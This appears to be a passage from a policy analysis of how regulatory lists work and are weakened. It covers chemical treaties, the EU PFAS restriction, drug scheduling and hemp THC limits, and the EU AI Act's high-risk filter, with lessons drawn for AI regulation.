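Governments also negotiate international lists of dangerous chemicals. The governments that belong to two of the main treaties, the Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, held the treaties' 2025 meetings together in Geneva and discussed some of the same chemicals under both.

A Rotterdam listing imposes light duties. Countries share information about the chemical, and each decides whether to allow imports. The Stockholm Convention is stricter. According to SPREP's *Key provisions of the Stockholm Convention*, countries must end the production, use, import and export of a chemical on the convention's main list, apart from specific exemptions.

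The Rotterdam Convention has a stricter voting rule than the Stockholm Convention. Rotterdam members must agree by consensus to add a chemical to the list, and the addition then binds every member, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments* page. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, Stockholm members also try for consensus but can fall back on a three-fourths majority of those present and voting. A country can opt out of a new Stockholm listing within a year. Twenty other countries, including China, India and Russia, are bound by a new listing only if they ratify it, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention*.

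| | Rotterdam Convention | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of a listing | Countries share information and decide whether to accept imports | Countries end production, use and trade, apart from exemptions |
| Votes needed | Consensus | Consensus or, as a last resort, three-fourths |
| Can a country stay outside a new listing? | No | Yes |
| New chemicals on the agenda in 2025 | 10 | 3 |
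| New chemicals listed in 2025 | 2 | 3, all with exemptions |

Because Rotterdam Convention members list chemicals by consensus, a few countries can delay a listing. Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile, the white form of asbestos, met all the criteria for listing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) reports that many countries supported listing it at the Geneva meeting, but six opposed it. Those six delayed the decision until the next meeting, as opponents had done at earlier ones.

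Countries that produce the chemicals were responsible for almost all the remaining blockages, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The two pesticides that were listed, carbosulfan and a strong formulation of fenthion, had previously been opposed by countries that used them. Members had agreed in 2015 that the fenthion formulation met the criteria, so the objections delayed its listing by ten years.

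Governments' positions are only indirect evidence of lobbying by companies. The opponents also argued on the merits that a Rotterdam listing does more in practice than the treaty requires. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, a category that governments aim to phase out of agriculture by 2035. Argentina and others complained that private certification bodies read a listing as a ban and refuse to certify crops grown with the chemical. Observers at the meeting replied that major certifiers had classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous without waiting for a listing.

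Supporters of listing have tried to get around the veto. A 2023 proposal, described in a brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023), would have created a second list, to which a three-fourths majority could add blocked chemicals. The list would have applied only to countries that ratified the change. The proposal also needed three-fourths of the votes and narrowly fell short. In 2025 Kazakhstan suggested a rule letting members drop an item from the agenda after three unsuccessful meetings. This could have allowed opponents to keep a chemical off the list permanently by blocking it repeatedly, but the idea was abandoned during discussion.

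The pesticide chlorpyrifos came up under both treaties within a few days. Stockholm members agreed to eliminate it, but Rotterdam members then failed to agree even to share information about it, because Russia objected that it did not meet the criteria. The opt-in rule may help explain this result. Russia could let the Stockholm listing pass knowing it would not be bound without ratifying, whereas a Rotterdam listing would have applied to it automatically.

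The treaties differ in their duties as well as their voting rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the voting rules. Stockholm members also reached their 2025 decisions by agreement, without a vote. Still, if the consensus rule made no difference, adding chemicals should have been easier under the treaty with the lighter duties, and it was much harder. A few countries may have less reason to hold out when a vote is possible, and they certainly have something else to ask for when exemptions are available.

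### Exemptions after a chemical is listed

Stockholm members listed chlorpyrifos with time-limited exemptions for particular combinations of crop and pest, for locusts and leaf-cutting ants on farms, for cattle ticks, and for protecting building foundations against termites and wood-boring insects. Together, these exemptions cover a good part of what people use an insecticide for, so the listing will at first remove less chlorpyrifos than the word "elimination" suggests.

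A committee of scientific experts had already reviewed which uses needed an exemption. It looks for alternatives for every use it can identify, and it had found many of the requested exemptions unnecessary. Governments raised these again at the meeting, and some raised new ones, often citing food security. One delegate complained that the requests had "bypassed rigorous review".

The same thing happened with medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of chemicals that make plastics flexible and durable. Members agreed to eliminate them but exempted uses including conveyor belts in coal mines and certain cables, sealants and leather treatments. Some exemptions for replacement parts, space equipment and ammunition can last until 2041. At the end of the meeting, the EU asked other members to stop making late requests, although an observer said the EU had itself sought defence-related exemptions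 for these chemicals.

Members can also extend the time limits on exemptions. South Korea asked for more time to use firefighting foams containing two chemicals listed earlier, PFOA and PFOS, in installed systems. Members moved the exemption's end date from June 2026 to June 2030.

In 2025, members reopened a finished listing for the first time. They had agreed in 2023 to eliminate UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light. During the scientific review, the airline industry had assured the experts that it was already replacing UV-328 in its sealant tapes and adhesives, but this turned out to be wrong. Nearly 4,000 aircraft, each containing 8 or 9 grams of UV-328, were destined for more than 60 countries. Those countries risked breaking the treaty when the aircraft arrived, and several had opted out of the listing.

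Members accepted Ethiopia's proposal for a new exemption for the aircraft. It expires by the end of 2030, and countries that use it must report every year. The amounts involved are tiny, and the episode looks more like a mistake about a supply chain than a lobbying success. But delegates worried that if companies could get an exemption after a listing, they might have less reason to give the experts accurate information beforehand. Members therefore adopted a second decision that strongly urged governments not to add exemptions in this way again.

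An exemption is less visible than a deletion. Anyone can check whether chlorpyrifos is on the Stockholm list, but working out how much of its use will stop requires knowing about crops, pests and building methods. Someone who only counted listed chemicals would consider the 2025 meeting a complete success for regulators, because all three candidates were added.

### Restricting a whole class of chemicals

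Listing chemicals one at a time works badly when manufacturers can choose among thousands of similar ones. The best-known case is PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* page describes them as a large class of synthetic chemicals that contain very strong carbon–fluorine bonds and do not easily break down in the environment. Manufacturers use them in products such as waterproof clothing, non-stick pans, medical devices and semiconductors.

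Roughly 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The auditors concluded that the EU was among the first to act against harmful PFAS, but that many remain unregulated and the legal framework is poorly suited to them. Between June 2008 and February 2019, the EU identified about 18 substances of very high concern a year. At that pace, listing 1,400 chemicals individually would take more than 75 years.

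Regulators can speed this up by listing related chemicals in groups. The Stockholm Convention has listed several families of PFAS this way, most recently the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids in 2025. The EU has since added that family to its rules on persistent pollutants, as Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports. But manufacturers can still switch to a PFAS outside the listed families, and Stockholm delegates spent much of their discussion of the long-chain acids on how to prevent that.

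The EU is now considering a restriction on the whole class of PFAS, much as some governments have tried to ban whole families of drugs. Restriction is a separate REACH procedure that can prohibit the manufacture, sale or use of chemicals that aren't on the Candidate List. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* says the proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals and calls it the most comprehensive restriction ever made under REACH.

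Five national authorities prepared the PFAS proposal, and the formal process began in July 2021. ECHA's committee on socio-economic effects adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. ECHA plans to send this and an earlier opinion from its risk committee to the Commission by the end of the year. The Commission will then propose a legal text for the member states to vote on (ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026)). The EU still has no general ban on PFAS, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is expected in early 2027.

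The two committees agree that the EU needs a broad restriction, but they differ on exemptions. The risk committee favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses (Linklaters, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*). If the Commission grants exemptions, the risk committee wants extra safeguards, such as labels and instructions for safe use and disposal (ECHA, 2026). Campaign groups have accepted that there will be some exemptions, but want few of them, with strict time limits (EEB, *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”*, 2026).

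The public argument has therefore moved largely to exemptions, and an earlier consultation gives an idea of who takes part. In 2021, ECHA received 161 comments on a draft opinion about another restriction, 137 from companies and trade associations and eight from campaign groups. The uses people had raised included firefighting foam for large tanks, textiles in engine bays, filters, and coatings for inkjet photo paper. Most companies in such a consultation are defending one product, just as they would if the law listed products separately.

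Exemptions for particular uses limit how much a single broad rule can discourage lobbying. Mahoney and Sanchirico's case for general rules assumes that a party cannot weaken only its own duties, but an exemption for one use lets it do that. The maker of photo paper can ask to keep its coating without helping the makers of frying pans, so the broad rule starts to work like a list of separate rules. However, a class-wide restriction with exemptions still covers a product unless somebody makes a case for leaving it out, whereas a list omits the product unless a regulator acts.

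Companies could also try to change the definition of PFAS, since moving one family of chemicals outside it would exempt every use of those chemicals at once. There is little sign so far that any have succeeded. The risk committee endorsed a restriction on the whole group, and the consultation on the socio-economic committee's draft covered the full scope of the original proposal. This doesn't show how hard companies tried, and they will have another opportunity when the Commission drafts the law.

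The talks on chlorinated paraffins show why the definition deserves attention. The Stockholm treaty's experts thought they had settled which molecules belonged to the group and how much chlorine they had to contain. Governments reopened the question in Geneva, and the discussion ran well into the second week. By then many delegations' specialists had gone home, and only a few of the remaining negotiators fully understood the chemistry.

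## Drug scheduling: substances that the list does not name

Drug regulators have dealt with unlisted substitutes for longer than chemical regulators have. Most countries control drugs by naming them on ranked lists called schedules, and underground chemists can often avoid the list by slightly altering a molecule. Governments have responded with laws that cover similar substances, whole chemical families, or anything that affects the mind. The United States tried a numerical limit for products made from hemp, and sellers soon found ways around it. Drug companies have spent decades openly trying to influence which substances the schedules name.

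### How scheduling works

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted way to use them safely, such as heroin and LSD. Schedule II drugs are also prone to abuse, but doctors may prescribe them. Schedules III to V are for drugs with progressively less potential for abuse, and Schedule V includes some cough medicines with a little codeine. A drug's schedule affects who may make it, how pharmacies store and sell it, and how severely courts punish dealers.

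Congress can add a drug to the schedules, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) usually does it. The agency first asks the federal health department for a scientific evaluation, then weighs eight factors, including the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. The DEA cannot control a drug if the health department recommends against it. In an emergency, the DEA can put a drug in Schedule I for two years, and extend that by one year, while the full process runs.

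A drug that meets the criteria for scheduling is not controlled until someone lists it. The U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970* (1970), which contains the Controlled Substances Act, defines a controlled substance as one included in a schedule. The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), the main treaty on stimulants, sedatives and hallucinogens, likewise defines a psychotropic substance as any substance in its four schedules. Annex III of the AI Act works in much the same way.

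### Why alcohol and tobacco are not controlled substances

The American definition also excludes distilled spirits, wine, malt beverages and tobacco. This protects them better than leaving them off the schedules would have, because the DEA can add an unlisted drug that meets the criteria but cannot schedule something that Congress has placed outside the definition. Alcohol and tobacco would meet several of the criteria, since both cause dependence and have little medical use.

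There is a respectable argument for excluding alcohol and tobacco. According to case notes reproduced by the drug-information site Erowid, a federal court upheld the exclusion in 1980 on the ground that Congress thought other kinds of regulation suited them better. The official commentary on the 1971 treaty similarly argued that the treaty's controls would not solve the alcohol problem. Both products already had their own taxes and licences, and the United States had tried banning alcohol in the 1920s with poor results.

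We cannot tell from the statute who asked for the exclusion, so it is weak evidence of lobbying. These industries may hardly have needed to lobby. McAllister (2004), in *The global political economy of scheduling*, notes that governments have never made a serious joint effort to regulate alcohol consumption. An industry whose customers include most voters and legislators can expect an exemption without much lobbying.

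### How drug makers influenced the international schedules

The first international schedules came from a 1931 treaty on medicinal drugs. Many negotiators wanted the same controls for every drug. Germany, whose companies made most of the world's codeine, refused to sign unless codeine got lighter treatment. The delegates therefore created two groups and put codeine in the one with fewer reporting requirements. Germany also had a plausible medical argument. Codeine was less addictive than morphine, and if both involved the same paperwork, doctors would have less reason to choose the safer drug.

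McAllister argues that the schedules gave companies a new way to compete. A firm could gain sales if its drug was in a less restrictive schedule than a rival's, so manufacturers sent promotional material to medical authorities, disparaged competing products and offered helpful legal interpretations. Industries behind different list entries have a reason to fight when the list ranks its entries and their products compete for the same customers, even though Olson's theory suggests that they will mostly ignore each other.

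The early treaties also defined addictive drugs by their resemblance to opiates and cocaine, which left out newer stimulants and sedatives. Scandinavian governments began warning about amphetamines in the early 1950s. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Switzerland, all of which had drug industries to protect, helped delay international controls until 1971.

István Bayer, a UN official, was joint secretary of the technical committee at the 1971 conference. His *Development of the Convention on Psychotropic Substances, 1971* (Bayer, 1989) reproduces the lists that World Health Organization (WHO) experts had drawn up and describes how the final treaty differed. The experts formally recommended 38 substances and named another 69 that closely resembled drugs on their lists but for which they had less evidence.

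| Group in the WHO experts' lists | Substances named by the experts | Substances in the 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule I (strictest) | 10 | 10 |
| Schedule II | 5 | 6 |
| Schedule III | 5 | 5 |
| Schedule IV (weakest) | 18 | 11 |
| Similar drugs with less evidence | 69 | 0 |

The UN's drug commission dropped the 69 similar drugs before the conference began. The conference then moved phencyclidine from Schedule IV to Schedule II, deleted six other drugs from Schedule IV and refused every proposal to add one. The six included the tranquillisers diazepam (Valium) and chlordiazepoxide (Librium), which were among the best-selling medicines of the time.

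Bayer blames "very strong industrial lobbying" for the omission of diazepam and chlordiazepoxide. He was there, but offers no documents to support the claim. His comparison with two old sedatives, barbital and phenobarbital, is more convincing. Nobody had reported abuse of either by 1971, yet both stayed on the list, in his view because they no longer had any "protectors". The UN added diazepam, chlordiazepoxide and 31 related drugs to Schedule IV in 1984.

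The conference also left out the derivatives of listed drugs, such as their salts. This was potentially a much larger gap, since salts made up about 90% of the amphetamine and barbiturate compounds in question. Historians disagree about why it happened. Bayer calls it a technical error that the plenary meeting declined to correct because it seemed minor. Sinha (2001), in *The History and Development of the Leading International Drug Control Conventions*, says it appears to have been a deal, made while the technical experts were absent, to get manufacturing countries to sign. McAllister includes it among the ways countries with large drug industries weakened the treaty. UN officials later brought derivatives under control without renegotiating the treaty, so even a large gap was fairly easy to close once enough governments wanted to.

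A change to the listing criteria may have mattered more in the long run. The 1961 treaty on narcotics let the WHO recommend listing a substance if it was liable to similar abuse and had similar ill effects to one already listed. The UN used this test to control many opioids that no company had ever sold. The 1971 treaty also requires sufficient evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health and social problem. Sinha describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, which the United States and Britain pushed hardest for.

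Requiring evidence of harm favours drugs that few people have taken. The WHO experts had good documentation for only four of the barbiturates used as sleeping pills, and warned that this was probably because those four had sold well, not because they were more addictive than the rest.

No industry backed psychedelics when the 1971 conference put them in the strictest schedule. The Swiss company Sandoz had stopped making LSD by 1965, after its patent expired. In *Fear and Loathing in the United Nations*, Bergkvist, Barrett and colleagues (2026) searched archives in three places and found that UN bodies repeatedly called LSD a grave danger without explaining why. They conclude that psychedelics were easy targets because no companies defended them. Similarly, European officials listed many chemicals that no local company made.

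Industry's absence is only part of the explanation. Delegates also thought psychedelics had no medical use, which favored a strict schedule regardless of who lobbied, and newspapers were running many alarming stories about LSD. Psychedelics also had some defenders, since the United States and Mexico kept peyote and other psychedelic plants out of the treaty, partly to protect religious ceremonies.

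### Variants that nobody has listed

Officials use the term "new psychoactive substances" for the altered drugs that chemists make to escape the schedules. Shops used to sell them as "legal highs". The EU's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 of them by the end of 2024. At the peak, in 2014 and 2015, it learned of about 100 new ones a year.

The pace has slowed since then, but regulators are still behind. In 2024 the agency recorded 47 substances that nobody had reported in Europe before. The UN's drug commission added six substances to the international schedules at its March 2025 meeting. Many of the 47 will disappear from the market before they harm many people, so regulators do not need to list them all. But regulators cannot easily tell which ones will spread, and the 1971 criteria encourage them to wait for evidence.

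The makers of these variants generally don't lobby. They have no trade association and would be foolish to submit comments on a proposed listing. The gap comes from the list's design and would exist even if no company had ever influenced the schedules.

### The Analogue Act: anything similar to a listed drug

Congress tried to close the gap in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It applies to a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. In most courts, prosecutors must also show that the substance has a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would. If the substance is meant for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug.

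Sellers responded by marketing their products as bath salts, incense or plant food and labelling them "not for human consumption". Prosecutors can still argue that the products were meant for human consumption by citing the price, the packaging or what the seller told customers, but they have to gather that evidence for each case.

Similarity is also hard to prove. In 1992 prosecutors argued in a Colorado federal court that a stimulant called AET was an analogue of two listed hallucinogens. The court dismissed the charge, holding that the law was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because scientists disagreed on whether the structures were substantially similar. The DEA put AET in Schedule I by name the following year.

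Most courts have rejected similar challenges, and prosecutors still use the Act. But each case needs its own expert witnesses, and a jury's finding that one substance is an analogue does not bind the next jury. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had the features that made it an analogue. In Kaplow's terms the Act is a standard, because a court decides what it covers after the sale. This flexibility means that prosecutors must prove in every case that the substance is an analogue, and the simplest way to avoid that work is to add the drug to the list.

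### Fentanyl: listing a whole family

In 2018, variants of the opioid fentanyl were appearing faster than the DEA could list them, so it used a more precise method and temporarily placed all fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. Its order described several kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covered anything a chemist could make through one or more of them. Congress repeatedly extended the order and made it permanent in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act.

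A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to the class, so there is much less to argue about in court than under the Analogue Act. The class-wide rule also seems to have discouraged new variants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that law enforcement found about 90% fewer fentanyl-related substances in the two years after the order than in the two years before. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the order, since China, a major source, imposed its own class-wide controls in 2019.

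The order did not reduce deaths overall. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 70,000 in 2021. Most involved ordinary illegal fentanyl, which had been on the schedules for decades. Closing a gap in a list does little good if most of the harm comes from something the list already names.

The class leaves out nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids, so the DEA has had to schedule several of them individually. It also includes some molecules that government scientists found to have little or no opioid effect, and researchers complained that Schedule I rules would make it harder to look for useful medicines in the class. Fentanyl-type drugs that hospitals already used stayed in Schedule II, so the manufacturers with the most to lose had little reason to oppose the rule. Exemptions may similarly soften industry's opposition to Europe's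 proposed restriction on PFAS.

### Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act: anything that affects the mind

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The definition doesn't mention chemical structure, so altering the molecule no longer helps a seller if the product still has that effect.

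The definition is broad enough to cover coffee, so Parliament had to exempt alcohol, tobacco and nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs that other laws already control. An effect-based law therefore still involves a list, but it is a list of exemptions. A new psychoactive substance starts out illegal, and anyone who wants to sell it has to seek an exemption.

The first major dispute was about poppers, inhaled chemicals popular with some gay men. Several MPs objected to banning them. In March 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that poppers act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly, so they did not meet the definition. Ministers agreed, and poppers fell outside the ban without any change to the text. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, caused the opposite problem. Two prosecutions collapsed in 2017 after defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine. The Court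 of Appeal rejected that argument later that year, but in 2023 the government still listed nitrous oxide by name under the older drug law.

The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that open sale in shops had largely ended, and that more than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling the products. Among people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales, the share who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in the year before the Act to 1.2% a year later. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The percentages come from a household survey, which does not cover either group.

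The Act worked best against businesses that had a shop and something to lose. Under a list, they could change their stock and stay open, but the Act left them no such technical argument. It had much less effect on dealers who were willing to break the law.

### Hemp: a number that measured the wrong thing

In 2018 Congress legalised hemp, which is cannabis grown mainly for fibre, seed and non-intoxicating extracts. To separate hemp from marijuana, lawmakers set a limit of 0.3% by dry weight on delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Hemp and its derivatives are legal if they do not exceed that limit (Angell, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Turn Focus To Regulating Hemp THC Products*). The figure came from a 1976 botanical study, which used it to divide types of plant. The study's two authors said they had chosen it arbitrarily.

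The limit on delta-9 THC made sense for a crop but worked badly for products, because cannabis contains other compounds that can intoxicate people. Manufacturers turned legal hemp extract into delta-8 THC, a close relative of delta-9, and sold it in sweets and vapes. Others sold hemp flowers that were low in delta-9 THC until the customer heated them. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that delta-8 products fitted the definition of hemp, and said that Congress should fix any loophole it had created by mistake.

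Even delta-9 THC could stay within the limit, because a percentage allows more of it in a heavier product. At 0.3%, a 4-gram sweet can contain 12 milligrams. Many states with legal marijuana treat 5 or 10 milligrams as a full serving.

Congress rewrote the definition in November 2025 because the old THC limit had failed. PBS News' *What to know about the looming federal ban on THC-infused drinks* (2025) reports that the provision was buried in the bill that ended a government shutdown. The new definition counts all forms of THC, excludes compounds that the plant cannot make naturally, and limits a finished product to 0.4 milligrams of THC per container, one-thirtieth of what the sweet could contain before. Congress also told the Food and Drug Administration to publish lists of the relevant compounds.

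The dispute divided Kentucky's two senators and the alcohol industry. Senator Mitch McConnell, who had championed the 2018 legalisation, pushed for the rewrite. Senator Rand Paul tried to remove it and lost by 76 votes to 24. Trade groups for brewers, distillers and winemakers urged senators to reject Paul's amendment, while alcohol wholesalers, some of whom distributed hemp drinks, preferred regulation to a ban.

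In emails obtained by Politico, lobbyists for alcohol companies including Anheuser-Busch and Molson Coors continued their campaign by pressing senior state law enforcement officials to defend the hemp ban in Congress (summarised in Angell, 2026, *Alcohol Lobbyists Encouraged Law Enforcement Officials To Push For Federal Hemp Crackdown*). Brewers stood to gain from limits on a rival product, and they could lobby for a strict drug law without fearing it themselves because the 1970 Act had excluded beer by name.

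By then the industry opposing the ban was large too, worth $28 billion according to ABC News' *$28B hemp THC industry fights to save itself from looming federal ban* (2026). Most of that business had grown up since 2018, under the old definition. *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban* (Angell, 2026) describes growers from 13 states asking for regulation instead of a ban. The delivery company DoorDash has also lobbied to keep the products legal.

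These efforts have delayed most of the ban. It was due to start on 12 November 2026, but on 2 September President Trump signed a measure postponing most of it to 11 December, the day government funding runs out (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026). The part covering compounds that the plant cannot produce naturally took effect on the original date (Angell, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*, 2026). On 4 December, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* (Angell, 2026) reported that two senators had rewritten their bill to cancel the rest of the ban and regulate the products instead. They had little time left to attach it to the funding legislation.

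### What carries over to AI

Altering a molecule has no exact equivalent under Annex III, because the AI Act lists uses rather than software. A company that rebuilds its hiring tool with a different model still has a hiring tool. In this respect Annex III is closer to the British law, which is based on what a product does, than to the American schedules. It is still vulnerable to new, unlisted uses and to providers who describe a listed use as something else. A label such as "for general productivity, not for hiring decisions" could serve the same purpose as "not for human consumption".

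Hemp is the better comparison for compute thresholds. The 0.3% limit was simple, precise and easy to test, but it failed because products could intoxicate people through compounds that the test did not count. A compute threshold has the same weakness if developers can obtain dangerous capabilities while adding little to the training compute that is counted, for instance by deriving a small model from a larger one. The comparison is imperfect because hemp sellers deliberately designed intoxicating products to pass the test, whereas an AI developer may stay below a threshold because its methods have become more efficient.

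A similarity clause might work better for AI than the Analogue Act has for drugs. American courts demand clear wording before letting the government imprison someone, but most penalties in AI laws are fines, and an AI company can ask the regulator in advance whether a product is covered. Experts would still disagree about what counts as similar. Chemists could not agree on whether AET resembled two other molecules even though they knew the exact structure of all three, and nobody has a comparable description of what makes two AI models equally dangerous.

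Unlike the people who make illegal drugs, most AI companies also trade openly under their own names. Britain's experience suggests that a broad, effect-based rule would change such firms' behaviour more than criminals'. But companies that trade openly can also lobby, and the hemp industry became a serious political force within seven years of a badly drafted definition. If AI developers build profitable businesses on dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold, they will have the same reason to defend that threshold.

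## Filters and deletions in the AI Act's high-risk lists

In the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, a system was high-risk if its purpose matched an entry on the list of high-risk uses, and its provider could not argue otherwise. Most of those entries remain. But lawmakers have since let providers exempt some systems with a listed use, and in 2026 they removed machinery from the Act's direct scope after manufacturers asked them to.

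### How the filter arose

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, both had to approve the proposal, and both wanted an exception for harmless systems. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) compares their versions. The Council would have exempted a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have treated a system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to respond.

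The comparison was part of a protest by 118 organisations in September 2023. They wanted the automatic rule back, because a company would otherwise decide for itself whether the law applied to it. They also warned that national authorities would lack the staff to check these decisions, and that unscrupulous companies would gain an advantage over careful ones.

Negotiators kept the exception but made it narrower. In a compromise prepared for talks in early October, the Council of the EU (2023) treated every listed use as high-risk unless a system "exceptionally" posed no significant risk. Parliament's lawyers then issued a critical legal opinion, but leading members of Parliament kept the exemptions, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*.

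Parliament's lawyers had not issued a formal opinion. When Schmalenberger asked Parliament for the document, it supplied an informal paper dated 13 October (*The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, 2023). Politicians could set such a paper aside more easily than an official finding. *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (Morgan Lewis, 2023) reports that the negotiators had agreed on the wording of Article 6 by 26 October.

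Under the final Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
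- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The examples come from the Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya publishes alongside the article. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions.

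| Version | When a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk tier | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Never | Nobody needs to |
| Council position, 2022 | Its output is purely accessory to a decision | The provider decides |
| Parliament position, 2023 | It poses no significant risk | The provider notifies an authority, which has three months to respond |
| Final Act, 2024 | It poses no significant risk, meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | The provider documents its reasons and registers the system; authorities can challenge it later |

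The final filter has stricter conditions than either earlier version, but it omits the three-month check that Parliament wanted. An authority that disagrees with a provider has to find the system and act after it is on sale.

### Who wanted the filter

The 118 organisations blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" but offered no documents to support this. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on documents the group obtained and describes intense lobbying by technology companies over the AI Act. It also cites earlier research showing that these companies had lobbied for self-assessment of high-risk systems while the Commission was drafting the proposal.

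However, self-assessment can mean either that a company checks whether its system meets the requirements or that it decides whether the requirements apply at all. The 2021 proposal let most providers of listed systems check their own compliance, but it let none of them decide whether the requirements applied. Lobbying before the proposal is therefore weak evidence about where the filter came from.

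Lawmakers also had a legitimate reason to want a filter. Without one, software that translates an asylum seeker's papers could face the same duties as software that estimates whether the person is lying. Both institutions came up with an exception, which suggests that this worry was widespread, although companies may have encouraged it in both places.

The critics may also have had some influence. A few weeks after the protest, the October draft kept profiling systems in the high-risk tier. Judged by the same standard as industry's influence, this timing proves little, but it fits the pattern of opponents limiting an exemption they could not stop.

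### A CV-screening tool under the filter

The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. But hiring products usually combine several functions, and the filter applies to them differently. The table shows how it would probably apply to four hypothetical tools, each sold separately.

| What the tool does | Condition it might meet | Does it profile people? | Likely result |
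|---|---|---|---|
| Copies job titles, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard table | Narrow procedural task or preparatory work | No, it evaluates nobody | Not high-risk |
| Corrects the grammar of a recruiter's finished notes on applicants | Improving completed human work | No | Not high-risk |
| Compares a recruiter's finished shortlists with earlier ones and flags unusual choices | Detecting decision patterns | Perhaps, if it evaluates the recruiter | Uncertain |
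| Scores applicants by how well they are likely to do the job | None | Yes | High-risk |

EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as predicting their performance at work. The scoring tool does this, so its provider cannot use the filter even if a recruiter makes every final decision. Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier, though it may help to show that a condition applies.

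Suppose the first tool also hid applications that lacked a required nursing licence. The provider should not be able to exempt it, though it might call applying such a simple rule a procedural task. The employment entry expressly covers filtering applications, and the tool would materially influence the decision because an applicant whom the recruiter never sees won't get the job.

Even the plain copying tool could do some damage. If it often misread foreign qualifications, recruiters would reject good applicants without realizing the tool had made a mistake. The filter exempts preparatory work on the assumption that it is fairly harmless, which is true only when someone is likely to notice the mistakes.

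A provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) points out that customers may also refuse to buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. This check should work better for a large bank with its own lawyers than for a small shop that is hiring two people.

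### The Commission's reading and the shorter register entry

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but did not publish a draft until 19 May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King et al., 2026) gave 23 June as the end of the consultation, but by mid-June Osborne Clarke gave 23 July, so the Commission seems to have allowed an extra month. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

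The draft guidelines interpret the filter narrowly. Osborne Clarke concludes that the filter could be less useful than many providers expect, because commercial systems for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually profile people in some way. If the final guidelines keep this interpretation, the filter will mostly exempt minor tools, and the protesters' fear that companies could escape all the substantive rules will look exaggerated. However, the filter is close to a standard in Kaplow's sense, and companies had another chance to ask for a wider interpretation during the consultation.

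Nobody can yet count the systems that leave the tier this way, because the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. When they do, the register will be the main public record. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to stop requiring exempted systems to register, but lawmakers refused. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes two items from the entry providers must submit.

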